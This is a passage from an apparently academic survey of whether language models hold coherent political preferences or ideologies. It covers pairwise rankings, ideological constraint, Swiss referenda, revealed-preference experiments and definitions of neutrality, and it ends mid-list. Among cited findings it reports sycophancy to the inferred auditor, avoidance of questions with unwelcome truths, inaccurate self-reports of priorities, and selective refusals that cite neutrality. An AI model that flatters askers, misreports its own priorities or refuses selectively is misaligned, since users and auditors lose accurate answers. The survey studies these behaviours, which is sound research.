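The argument against indexing preferences by setting is that it can explain away any contradiction. A researcher could treat "a carbon tax, chosen for a news article" and "a carbon tax, chosen for a Reddit post" as two different options. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a decision became part of the options, each option would appear in only one decision, and that choice would give little guidance about any other. Salant and Rubinstein prove that if an observer can't see the frames,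 and nothing restricts how they work, any pattern of choices could have come from some frame-dependent rule. People also want to know a model's preferences so they can predict its answers in untested settings, and a separate preference for each setting doesn't help with that.

The orderings may not reflect the model's own preferences. When it drafts a Reddit post, it may be predicting what Reddit users would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Researchers could investigate this by asking the model separately which option the readers would prefer, and checking whether those answers match its own choices in that context.

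The claim that a model has a separate ordering in each setting can be empty, depending on how many questions each setting contains. If each setting contained only one pair, any answers would fit the claim. With four policies and three settings, random answers would form an ordering in every setting about 5% of the time, but would form the same ordering in all three only about once in 11,000 tries. Separate orderings are therefore a much weaker claim than a single ordering, but random answers would still usually fail the test.

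Preferences that depend on the setting are therefore meaningful if the researcher fixes the settings in advance and asks about many pairs in each. A stronger test would use ten different prompts for each setting, fit an ordering to the answers from five of them, and predict the answers to the other five. If the news-article ordering predicts answers to the new news-article prompts no better than the Reddit ordering does, there is no reason to think that the model's preferences differ between the two settings.

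This view doesn't require a true, context-free ranking beneath the choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises behavioural economists for assuming that people have one. In Trhlik and colleagues' utility experiment, the bare question was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after the Reddit post, which is a reason not to treat a language model's answers to it as such a ranking. "The model prefers a carbon tax to a wealth tax" is therefore incomplete unless the preference holds across the settings tested or the researcher names the setting where it holds.

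## Does a consistent ranking amount to an ideology?

A consistent ranking describes only the policies on the researcher's list. An ideology also predicts views on policies outside that list. For example, someone who knows that a voter is left-wing can guess what the voter thinks of a wealth tax. To show that a model has an ideology, a researcher therefore has to show that its answers on some issues predict its answers on others. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't show this, because those pairs contain only policies already on the list.

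### Rankings that fit no position on a left–right line

Suppose a wealth tax, a carbon tax, school vouchers and border enforcement lie on a line from left to right. Someone with a position on this line ranks the policies by how close they are to that position. If the position moves along the line, the ranking changes only at the midpoint between two policies. Four policies form six pairs, so their midpoints divide the line into at most seven stretches, each with its own ranking. At most seven of the 24 possible rankings therefore correspond to a position on the line. With ten policies, at most 46 of about 3.6 million do.

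A model could rank the wealth tax first, followed by border enforcement, the carbon tax and vouchers. Its pairwise answers would contain no cycle, and a utility scale would fit them perfectly. But no position on the left-right line produces this ranking, because a model closest to the wealth tax, the leftmost policy, would be furthest from border enforcement, the rightmost, and would rank it last.

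Suppose the country has a left-wing party that ranks the policies from left to right and a right-wing party that ranks them in reverse. The model's ranking matches the left-wing party's on four of the six pairs, so counting matching pairs would show a mild lean to the left. But the model's ranking puts both the wealth tax and border enforcement above the other two policies, and neither party's does.

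### Ideological constraint

The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "constraint" for the degree to which a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. He argued in 1964 that most people's opinions show little constraint, and that the exceptions are mainly people who follow politics. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague survey questions add random error to the answers, which makes people look less consistent than they are.

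Random error pulls correlations toward zero. Suppose two opinions have a true correlation of 0.6, but 40% of the variation in the answers to each question reflects real differences between people. The answers will then correlate at 0.24. Averaging the answers to ten such questions on each subject would raise the correlation to 0.52.

Asking a language model the same question again won't reduce the errors that come from wording and option order, so the researcher has to vary both and average the results.

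*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) tested Converse's claims on surveys of 1.14 million people. It placed people on four scales, including one for social liberalism and one for economic left and right. In the 83 countries with enough data, the median correlation between social and economic positions was −0.015, and the correlation exceeded 0.1 in only 19 countries. It was highest in the United States, at 0.70, and lowest in Austria, at −0.47, where socially conservative people tend to be on the economic left.

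Correcting for measurement error moved the median correlation only to −0.021, so Achen's argument doesn't explain the result. Converse's second claim held in the countries where the two positions are positively correlated. In the 11 such countries with data on political interest, the median correlation rose from 0.12 in the least interested third to 0.36 in the most interested third. The economic scale is the study's weakest, since in many countries it is based on a single question about redistribution.

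These results affect which combinations of views count as odd. A model that favours both a wealth tax and border enforcement would fit neither side in the United States but might resemble many Austrian voters. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an actor whose social and economic positions are unrelated is typical by world standards. But a correlation requires many respondents, and a single model supplies only one social and one economic position. Researchers can therefore measure constraint in this sense across a group of models, or across many roles played by one model, but not from one model's default answers.

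### Estimating one dimension from many answers

Researchers usually derive the left–right line from people's answers. Suppose a survey asks voters about five proposals and codes each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. Answers on four of the proposals correlate with one another at 0.5, and answers on the fifth, nuclear power, are uncorrelated with the rest. Principal component analysis, the method behind the political map in *Utility Engineering*, then gives each of the four related proposals a weight of 0.5 and nuclear power a weight of 0. Each voter's score is the weighted sum of their answers, and these scores account for half of the variation in the answers.

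| Respondent | Wealth tax | Carbon tax | School vouchers | Border enforcement | Nuclear power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voter | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Right-wing voter | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Voter with no opinions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Readers can infer four of the left-wing voter's five answers from the score, because only four liberal answers can produce −2. The model's score gives them very little information, because the model took a side on every question but has the same score as a voter with no opinions. The model's answer on nuclear power doesn't affect its score.

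Item response models are a common alternative. They set the probability of a conservative answer to 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the respondent's position, b is the position at which answers split evenly, and a measures how sharply the question separates left from right. For a question about nuclear power, a would be about 0.

A statistical program will find dimensions in almost any set of answers, but they need not be political. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia varied the prompts for their simulated Chilean voters in 12 conditions and fitted a two-dimensional map to the choices in each. The maps predicted between 76% and 83% of held-out choices. In six of the conditions, the prompt left out the real person's left–right position. When the researchers used the map and demographic data from those conditions to classify people as left or right, they were correct only 52% to 56% of the time. Always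 guessing the larger group would have been correct 57% of the time. The left–right axis had therefore come from the prompt, although the choices still fitted a map without it.

### Models compared with legislators, judges and voters

*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, and American voters. Playing each role in turn, the models voted on bills, decided 59 cases, and answered 46 questions from a national survey of 60,000 people.

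The models' apparent politics depended on the comparison group. They fell between the two parties on the main dimension of congressional voting, but on a second dimension, related to civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democratic legislators. Most models also fell between the liberal and conservative justices, but compared with voters they were closest to strong Democrats. The survey scale explained only 32% of the variation in voters' answers.

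Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a small overall lean can result from extreme positions that offset one another, as it does for many moderate voters. The figures below come from a revised version of the study, which covers 43 models. On each issue, 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat and 1 is that of the average strong Republican. The bottom row is a simple average of the eight scores.

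| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.18 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
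| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's average is close to the median voter's, but the model is left of strong Democrats on healthcare and spending and right of strong Republicans on gun control. GPT-4o is much more consistent. The full table covers 39 models. About 54% of their issue scores are left of the average strong Democrat and 4% are right of the average strong Republican, so the most extreme positions in this version are mostly on the left and don't cancel out.

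"Extreme" is also a strong word for some of these scores. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, −0.21, probably because they gave the liberal answer to every question. Such a model would be left of the average strong Democrat only because some strong Democrats gave a conservative answer. Each issue score is also based on only four to eight questions. On immigration, which has four questions, most models score 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94, so a single answer may move a model about half the distance between the parties.

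The study also measured inconsistency by coding answers as +1 or −1 and calculating the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance was about 0.8 for the median voter and averaged 0.6 for strong partisans, and the typical model in the first version was close to the partisans. With this coding, the variance always equals 1 minus the square of the average, so it adds no information to the average. A variance of 0.6 means that about 82% of the answers fall on one side. When the only options are "support" and "oppose", even a respondent with mild views on everything must split the answers evenly to average 0. Evidence of offsetting positions therefore has to come from the scores on separate issues.

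Some unusual combinations of political positions may reflect response habits. Mistral Nemo, a main example in the first version, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but conservative on gun control and police. The revised version omits it and three other models from the issue table because of refusals, unstable answers or sensitivity to answer order. Another of the four, Llama 3.2 1B, had been the most conservative model in the comparison with justices. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, its responses to the voter survey agreed with one another no better than chance.

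### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referenda

Barmettler tested whether a model's position on the Smartvote questionnaire predicts its votes on actual proposals. Smartvote helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler used 67 of its 75 questions and built the political scale from the answers of 184 members of parliament. The 66 models varied less along the main axis than the members of most parties did. They usually agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones.

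Nine leading models then voted on 48 federal referenda held between 2021 and 2026. In the main test they read a short official summary in German and answered only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these questions, which left eight usable models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

For each of eight models, Barmettler correlated the parties' positions from left to right with the model's agreement with them, to see where agreement peaked. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda. None of the referendum correlations was individually significant, and the models agreed most with parties near the centre on the referenda. They agreed with the Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire,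 but 22 points less on the referenda.

The correlation rose in all eight models, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). This is good evidence of a shift, but the change of answer scale may explain part of it. On the four-point questionnaire, a model that answered "rather yes" when a politician answered "rather no" still got an agreement score of 75%, whereas opposite answers on a referendum scored 0. Barmettler argues that the new scale can lower agreement but can't reverse its direction from left to right. That is reasonable if the models' underlying answers stay the same, but a model may choose differently when it can't give a mild answer. Repeating the questionnaire with only "yes" and "no" would test this.

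A habit of voting no can also make a model look centrist. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the 48 referenda and Mistral Large on 83%. Both mostly voted no whether yes was the progressive or the conservative vote. Mistral rejected 78% of the 23 progressive proposals and 88% of the 17 conservative ones. Suppose a left-wing party supports all 23 progressive proposals and opposes the 17 conservative ones, a right-wing party does the reverse, and a centrist party opposes 30 of the 40. A model that always votes no would agree with the left-wing party 43% of the time, the right-wing party 58% and the centrist party 75%. But the other six models had no significant tendency toward yes or no, so this habit can't explain the whole shift.

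A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or the right. The correlation was −0.25, but the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.8 and +0.6. The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship because it covered only eight models, and their questionnaire positions were very similar.

Some models may have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of the referenda. Memorisation could explain the shift toward the centre if centrist parties were usually on the winning side, though Barmettler argues that it can't, because a memorised result doesn't determine which party a model's votes match. Models with known release dates matched the results about as often in referenda held after their release as in earlier ones, but there were few later referenda.

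### The same votes in four languages

A model with an ideology should vote the same way whether it reads a proposal's summary in German or Italian, since the proposal's effects are the same. Barmettler gave the models the official summaries in all four national languages. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in every language on 98% of the referenda, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 94%. Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58%, and Mistral Large on 50%.

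Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian, but on 54% to 65% in the other languages. Mistral's share of yes votes was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The differences between the models' German and French votes did not match the differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons. The models' votes therefore don't seem to reflect the politics of each language's speakers.

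Questionnaire scores have been steadier than these votes. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. Every model stayed on the economic left in all three languages, although some moved much further than others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. When models played roles with different ideologies, the roles usually kept their relative positions. These results don't conflict with Barmettler's, because stable totals can hide changes in individual answers.

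### Knowing where parties stand

A model can produce a left-wing ranking by predicting what left-wing people tend to choose. The same Llama model imitated both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump for the *Utility Engineering* map, so its ability to produce a partisan ranking doesn't show which ranking, if either, is its own.

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested what seven models know about four parties in Japan and four in South Korea. They checked the models' answers against data from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record how much of each party's manifesto concerns each subject. When asked which of four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party.

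The models did much worse when asked to place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis. They chose the correct level 22.4% of the time, while always choosing the lowest level would have scored 37.9%. Most of their wrong answers were too high. They called an issue a moderate or major priority in 72.2% of cases, but the correct share was 33.7%. Accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt included the correct levels, so the models could use the scale but apparently lacked the facts. Attia and Chudziak suggest that texts often compare parties but rarely give the percentages.

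The study measured models' knowledge of what parties emphasise, not their knowledge of whether parties support or oppose a policy, and it didn't ask for the models' own views. But it shows that a model can order political actors without knowing how far apart they are. A model with the same kind of knowledge about policies could order them from left to right without a cycle, even if it preferred none of them. If a pairwise prompt led it to answer as a typical progressive would, the result would look like a left-wing ideology.

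The role in the prompt affects the answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction telling models to pretend to be a voter, the new answers agreed with the originals at an average kappa of 0.77. The average fell to 0.62 when they asked models to answer as language models instead. The original survey therefore partly measured how models portray a voter.

Missing knowledge can also make a model look less ideological than it is. In the revised version of the study, the models' survey answers were fairly consistent, but in Supreme Court cases the median model split its votes almost evenly between the majority positions of the two sides. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a case or bill rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A model may lean left only where it recognises the left-wing answer. The same could be true of many voters, so this wouldn't rule out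 an ideology in the as-if sense. But the lean would then poorly predict the model's answers on unfamiliar proposals.

A researcher could test whether a model's consistent ranking reflects an ideology or knowledge of what the left and right support by writing new proposals and attributing each to a left-wing party in half of the trials and a right-wing party in the other half. If the model's choices follow the party names, its ranking reflects that knowledge. The case for calling the ranking an ideology is much stronger if the choices follow the proposals' effects and the model's answers on taxation predict its answers on policing or schools.

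## Do the answers predict what a model does?

When a model picks a carbon tax over a wealth tax in a pairwise question, it only replies with a letter. Even if an ideology predicted the model's answers on every issue, the same ranking might not shape the summaries, advice and reports it writes. In the experiments so far, pairwise rankings have predicted advice on closely related questions very well, but have predicted the quality of a model's work poorly or not at all.

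### Stated and revealed preferences

A choice in a hypothetical case is a stated preference. A revealed preference comes from a choice that has a consequence for the chooser, such as buying one car instead of another. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ, so economists who study gambles usually let participants play one of the gambles they picked. The axioms in the earlier sections are called "revealed preference" axioms, but they test only whether choices are consistent with each other. A model's hypothetical answers can satisfy all of them and still be stated preferences.

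Money has no obvious value to a language model, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used work as the consequence of a choice, and each model had to carry out the task it picked. Researchers can't do the same for policies, because they can't enact a carbon tax when a model chooses it. They can only promise the model a political outcome or look for signs of the preference in its other work.

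A model's answer about a specific scenario has no consequences either. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared what it called stated and revealed preferences by asking models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then giving them specific cases. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching cases, a self-driving car could avoid five pedestrians by hitting one or two other people. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash between the general questions and the specific cases.

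Wang and colleagues object that the cases were hypothetical too, so the gap is between two stated preferences, one abstract and one specific. Some of the pairs also cover different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching case, the model plays a man called Peter and picks between two women. A model can describe what most people do and choose differently for Peter without contradicting itself. Chance may also explain part of the gap. If a model's true share were 50% in both settings and each estimate came from ten independent answers, the two estimates would differ by about 18 percentage points on average.

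The results suggest that a model's support for a principle poorly predicts its choice in a particular case. Similarly, Barmettler found that models' questionnaire positions did not predict their votes on Swiss referenda.

### What the model takes the question to mean

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that we can infer preferences from choices only if we also know the chooser's beliefs. Suppose a model ranks policies only by how much they cut emissions, and picks a wealth tax over a carbon tax because it expects the government to spend the wealth tax revenue on wind farms. A researcher who didn't know this would conclude that the model prioritizes reducing inequality over cutting emissions.

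For a language model, the relevant beliefs include what it takes the question to mean. "Which policy do you prefer?" could be a request for the model's own ranking, for the view of most economists, or for the answer the user hopes to hear. If the model predicts the answer the user hopes to hear, its choices could be perfectly transitive because the user it imagines has a consistent ranking.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three sets of political questions and varied only who the prompt said was asking. Across 30,990 responses, the answers shifted with the asker's identity. They conclude that standard audits partly measure how models accommodate the person they infer to be the auditor. Leaving the asker's identity out of the prompt may not prevent this, because a long list of policy questions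 already suggests that a researcher is asking.

### Recovering priorities from decisions

Researchers can account for a model's beliefs about facts by measuring them separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In separate prompts, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

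The probability is needed to interpret the decision. Leaving deferral aside, a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected costs should diagnose the illness when

p × (cost of missing an illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the probability of illness. A model that diagnoses an illness it considers 20% likely must regard a missed case as at least four times as costly as a false alarm. If it considers the illness 50% likely, the same diagnosis implies only that a missed case is at least as costly.

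Yamin and colleagues used a random utility model to find the costs that best explained each model's decisions. They also asked each model directly what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, implied the model's actual decision.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs inferred when the prompt included the model's own probability |
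|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities were inaccurate, and usually exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The comparison favours the priorities inferred from the models' decisions, though, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every case in some tasks, which made their decisions easy to fit.

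Reminding a model of its own probability estimate changed the inferred penalties as well as the fit. Models deferred less often, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. A model's apparent priorities therefore depended on whether the prompt included its own estimate. The patients were only descriptions, so these decisions were hypothetical by the standard that Wang and colleagues apply to Gu and colleagues.

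The method would still be useful for policies. A researcher could ask a model how much revenue a wealth tax would raise and how far a carbon tax would cut emissions, then ask it to choose between the two taxes. Two models that choose differently may have the same priorities but different forecasts. The researcher could check this by giving both models the same forecasts and asking again.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

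Wang and colleagues gave 20 models from ten companies three kinds of choice. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 numbers to Roman numerals. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly from Quora. In the third, it chose between professional tasks from different industries and began the one it had picked. The researchers cut this work off after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

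The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The pooled estimate implies that, other things being equal, they would choose a question with no unwelcome truth over one of these about 86% of the time.

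More capable models also gave fewer cyclic answers. For the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67. Position bias may explain part of this. The researchers randomised the order of the options on each trial, so a model that always picked the first one would produce random winners and therefore many cycles. Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation fell to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25, which is compatible with no relationship.

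Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because they regard cyclic choices as incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a model will pick. But a model can stop favouring the first option without forming more consistent preferences among the tasks.

The choices in this study are between tasks, and the method doesn't transfer easily to politics. A researcher could let a model choose between writing an essay for a carbon tax and one for school vouchers, then make it write the one it chose. The choice would have a consequence, but it would reveal a preference between essays rather than between policies. The model might pick the carbon tax because it has seen more arguments about it, or because the topic seems less likely to upset the user.

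### Promising a preferred policy as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman tried to connect policies to behaviour by offering the policies as rewards. After fitting the utility scales described earlier, they asked each of the seven models to write essays, grant-proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

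The outcomes included the 136 policies from those scales, and saving the lives of various animals and of people of various religions and nationalities. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, might write one essay to win funding for a Green New Deal and another on the same topic to win funding for a border wall. Three other language models then judged which piece was better. They saw each pair in both orders but did not see the promised rewards.

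If the models had worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly, the entries they wrote for those outcomes should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 comparisons, a quarter of which used policies as the rewards. They also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect differences in quality. The win rates exclude ties, which made up more than half of the main comparisons.

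| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
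| Highly ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The promised outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could do better work, since a plain instruction to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A larger gap in utility between the two rewards didn't reliably produce more wins, either overall or among the policies alone. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

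This is good evidence that outcomes a model ranks highly in pairwise comparisons are not strong incentives for it. Any average effect across these models and tasks probably raises the win rate by less than four percentage points above 50%. The result also makes it harder to interpret a fitted utility as the strength of a desire, because people would normally try harder to save a thousand lives than to save one.

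Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is weaker evidence about political bias, because a political preference could shape what a model writes without affecting how hard it works. A translator who dislikes a border wall may translate equally well whoever benefits, yet describe the wall unfavourably in an article about immigration. Zhou and Ackerman asked the judges about quality, not political slant, and told the models not to mention the reward in their work. A model that favoured a wealth tax in every essay about inequality could have produced the same win rates.

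The belief problem also applies here, because a model that doesn't expect any sponsor to pay has no reason to work harder, however much it prefers the policy. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, even after the researchers removed refusals, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a model could react to harmful content in a prompt out of trained caution, without expecting the harm to happen.

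Training may also push models to do equally good work for any acceptable purpose. None of the rewards Zhou and Ackerman tested improved the work, so the experiment can't show whether these models respond to any reward. They also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

Rankings from pairwise comparisons predict a model's behaviour much better when the later task resembles those comparisons. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to compare 72 entities in pairs. A simulated user who had won $1,000 then asked each model which of two entities to donate it to. The ranking from each model's donation advice correlated with its original ranking at 0.94 to 0.98.

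However, the two questions were nearly the same. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and someone who asks where to donate usually wants to know just that. The correlation therefore shows that the models gave the same judgement in two settings, but not that they steered users toward their own favourites. According to Slama and colleagues' revised abstract, the simulated users had priorities that either matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, and all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences. It would be more informative to know how closely the advice followed the model's ranking when the user's priorities conflicted with it.

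The refusals are more surprising, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused to give donation advice more often for entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of them cited a need for neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, compared with 1% to 2% for the highest-ranked quarter. If models do the same with policies, whether they appeal to neutrality could depend on how they rank the policy. But models might rank controversial entities low and also refuse to advise on them because they are controversial, so these correlations don't show that the ranking caused the refusals.

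The effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent. Slama and colleagues gave models reading questions and said that the user would donate a prize to a named entity if the answer was correct. Two models did better by less than one percentage point for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, such as finding information online or solving security puzzles, the researchers found no effect. They compared only ten entities per model on those tasks, so they could have missed a small effect.

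Slama and colleagues used a single type of entity and didn't disclose which, so the results can't be assumed to hold for political choices.

### An experiment that would test the link for politics

To find out whether a model's political ranking affects its ordinary work, a researcher would first get the ranking from the model's answers to pairwise questions about policies, asked in both option orders and in several settings. The same model would then do tasks that involve those policies but don't ask for its opinion, such as summarising articles about a wealth tax or preparing a briefing on how to pay for a rail line. People who didn't know the ranking would score how favourably each text treated each policy. The researcher would then check whether the policies the model ranked higher also got more favourable treatment.

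Several studies use parts of this design. *Framing the Narrative* compares answers on a five-point scale with open text from the same models. For seven open-weight models, the two formats gave scores on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases, with a moderate correlation of 0.58. But both formats asked about the political issue directly. The matched prompts also contained loaded terms or assumptions, which could have increased the agreement by pushing both scores in the same direction.

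Other studies measure slant in longer texts. In *POW* (2025), 27 models wrote essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, and an assessor rated each essay's position. Summaries are closer to ordinary use, because the prompt doesn't give the model a proposition to argue about. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles. Most models over-represented right-leaning content, although the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left. Most questionnaires give left-leaning results, but the models and topics also differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that the same model leans left in its answers and right in its writing.

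The experiment should also include tasks in which the model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools. A model could search for evidence on transport funding, choose which sources to read and divide a fixed budget between projects. The researcher would record the sources and the budget as well as the final text. Such choices can differ from answers to isolated questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested gave high weight to environmental outcomes in one-off choices but much less in strategic games. Similarly, a model might favour a carbon tax in pairwise questions but neglect emissions when it plans a budget.

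A model's political slant may affect what it does even when it isn't writing about policy. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that telling models to play a political role changed their performance and thresholds on sensitive classification tasks, though a model's position on the Political Compass had no simple relationship to harm.

The researcher would need to separate the model's ranking from what the sources say. Most models might write favourably about a child tax credit because most articles about it are favourable, and they might rank it highly for the same reason. The researcher could therefore compare how different models summarise the same articles. If the ranking predicts slant, a model that ranks a wealth tax much higher than another model does should also describe the tax more favourably. The researcher should also ask each model, in separate conversations, what effects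 it expects from each policy and which answer it thinks the user wants, then check whether the ranking still predicts slant after accounting for both.

The list of policies has to be long to reliably detect a link between rank and slant. With ten policies, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a link only if the correlation were at least about 0.8. With the 136 policies that Zhou and Ackerman used, a correlation of about 0.24 would be enough.

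## What each pattern implies for claims of neutrality or bias

Companies, newspapers and governments mean different things when they call language models neutral or biased, and pairwise answers are relevant to only some of those meanings. Two models that behave in completely different ways can also get the same score. A claim of neutrality or bias is therefore only as clear as its definition, and it covers only the kinds of prompts tested.

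### Five senses of neutrality

The sense of neutrality closest to revealed preference theory is indifference. A model that is indifferent between a wealth tax and an income tax cut picks each about half the time, regardless of the order of the options or who asks, and a small improvement to either policy makes the model favor that policy.

A model abstains, or declines to choose, when it replies that it doesn't take sides or picks "neither" if that is an option. Forced-choice prompts rule out abstention.

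Equal treatment concerns how a model answers two requests that are identical except that left and right are swapped. Under the standard in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a model does badly if it defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and offers only bullet points for the opposing one, regardless of how the model itself ranks the two.

Balance across issues means that a model's left-wing and right-wing answers roughly even out over a list of questions. The result depends on which questions are included, so a researcher can shift it by adding questions about taxes and dropping questions about crime.

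Whether both sides approve of a response depends on who reads it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral response as one that opposing groups approve of equally and as much as possible. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two groups' average approval of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A response lies on the Pareto frontier if no other response would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Along the frontier, one group's approval falls as the other's rises, so if the frontier is continuous and each group has some response that it likes more than the other group does, s₁ and s₂ are equal at exactly one point.

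Their results show why equal approval isn't enough. Averaged over 20 US issues, texts with one paragraph for each side scored 0.68 with the more conservative group and 0.69 with the more liberal one. Grok 4.1's default answers had an equally small gap, but both groups liked them less, with scores of 0.60 and 0.61.

### Bias without a preference

"Bias" also has several meanings. It can mean a stable ranking that puts one side's policies higher, a systematic slant in what a model writes, unequal help for the two sides, or a slant that readers perceive. Some researchers measure bias as distance from a reference group, such as voters or members of parliament, so a model can be left of one group and in the middle of another.

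Of these patterns, only the stable ranking requires a coherent preference. Suppose a model compares three left-wing policies and three right-wing ones, and picks the left-wing policy in all nine left-right pairs. Among the left-wing policies, it picks the wealth tax over the carbon tax, the carbon tax over a higher minimum wage, and the minimum wage over the wealth tax. No utility scale fits these answers, but the model still leans left whenever the two sides compete.

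That model at least favours one side consistently. A model can also appear slanted even if its answers don't depend on the policies. If it answers yes to every proposal, it will look left-wing on a questionnaire where the left supports 60 of the 100 proposals, and right-wing if the right supports 60 instead.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias, and only one of them involves stating a preference:

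- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another when the user didn't ask for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

### Five models that pick the left-wing option half the time

Suppose a researcher writes 20 questions on different issues, each offering a left-wing and a right-wing policy, and asks each question 100 times. The left-wing policy comes first in half of the trials. The prompt describes the user as left-wing in half of the trials with each order, and as right-wing in the rest. Five hypothetical models all pick the left-wing policy in 50% of the 2,000 trials:

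- The indifferent model ranks the two policies in each pair equally and picks at random.
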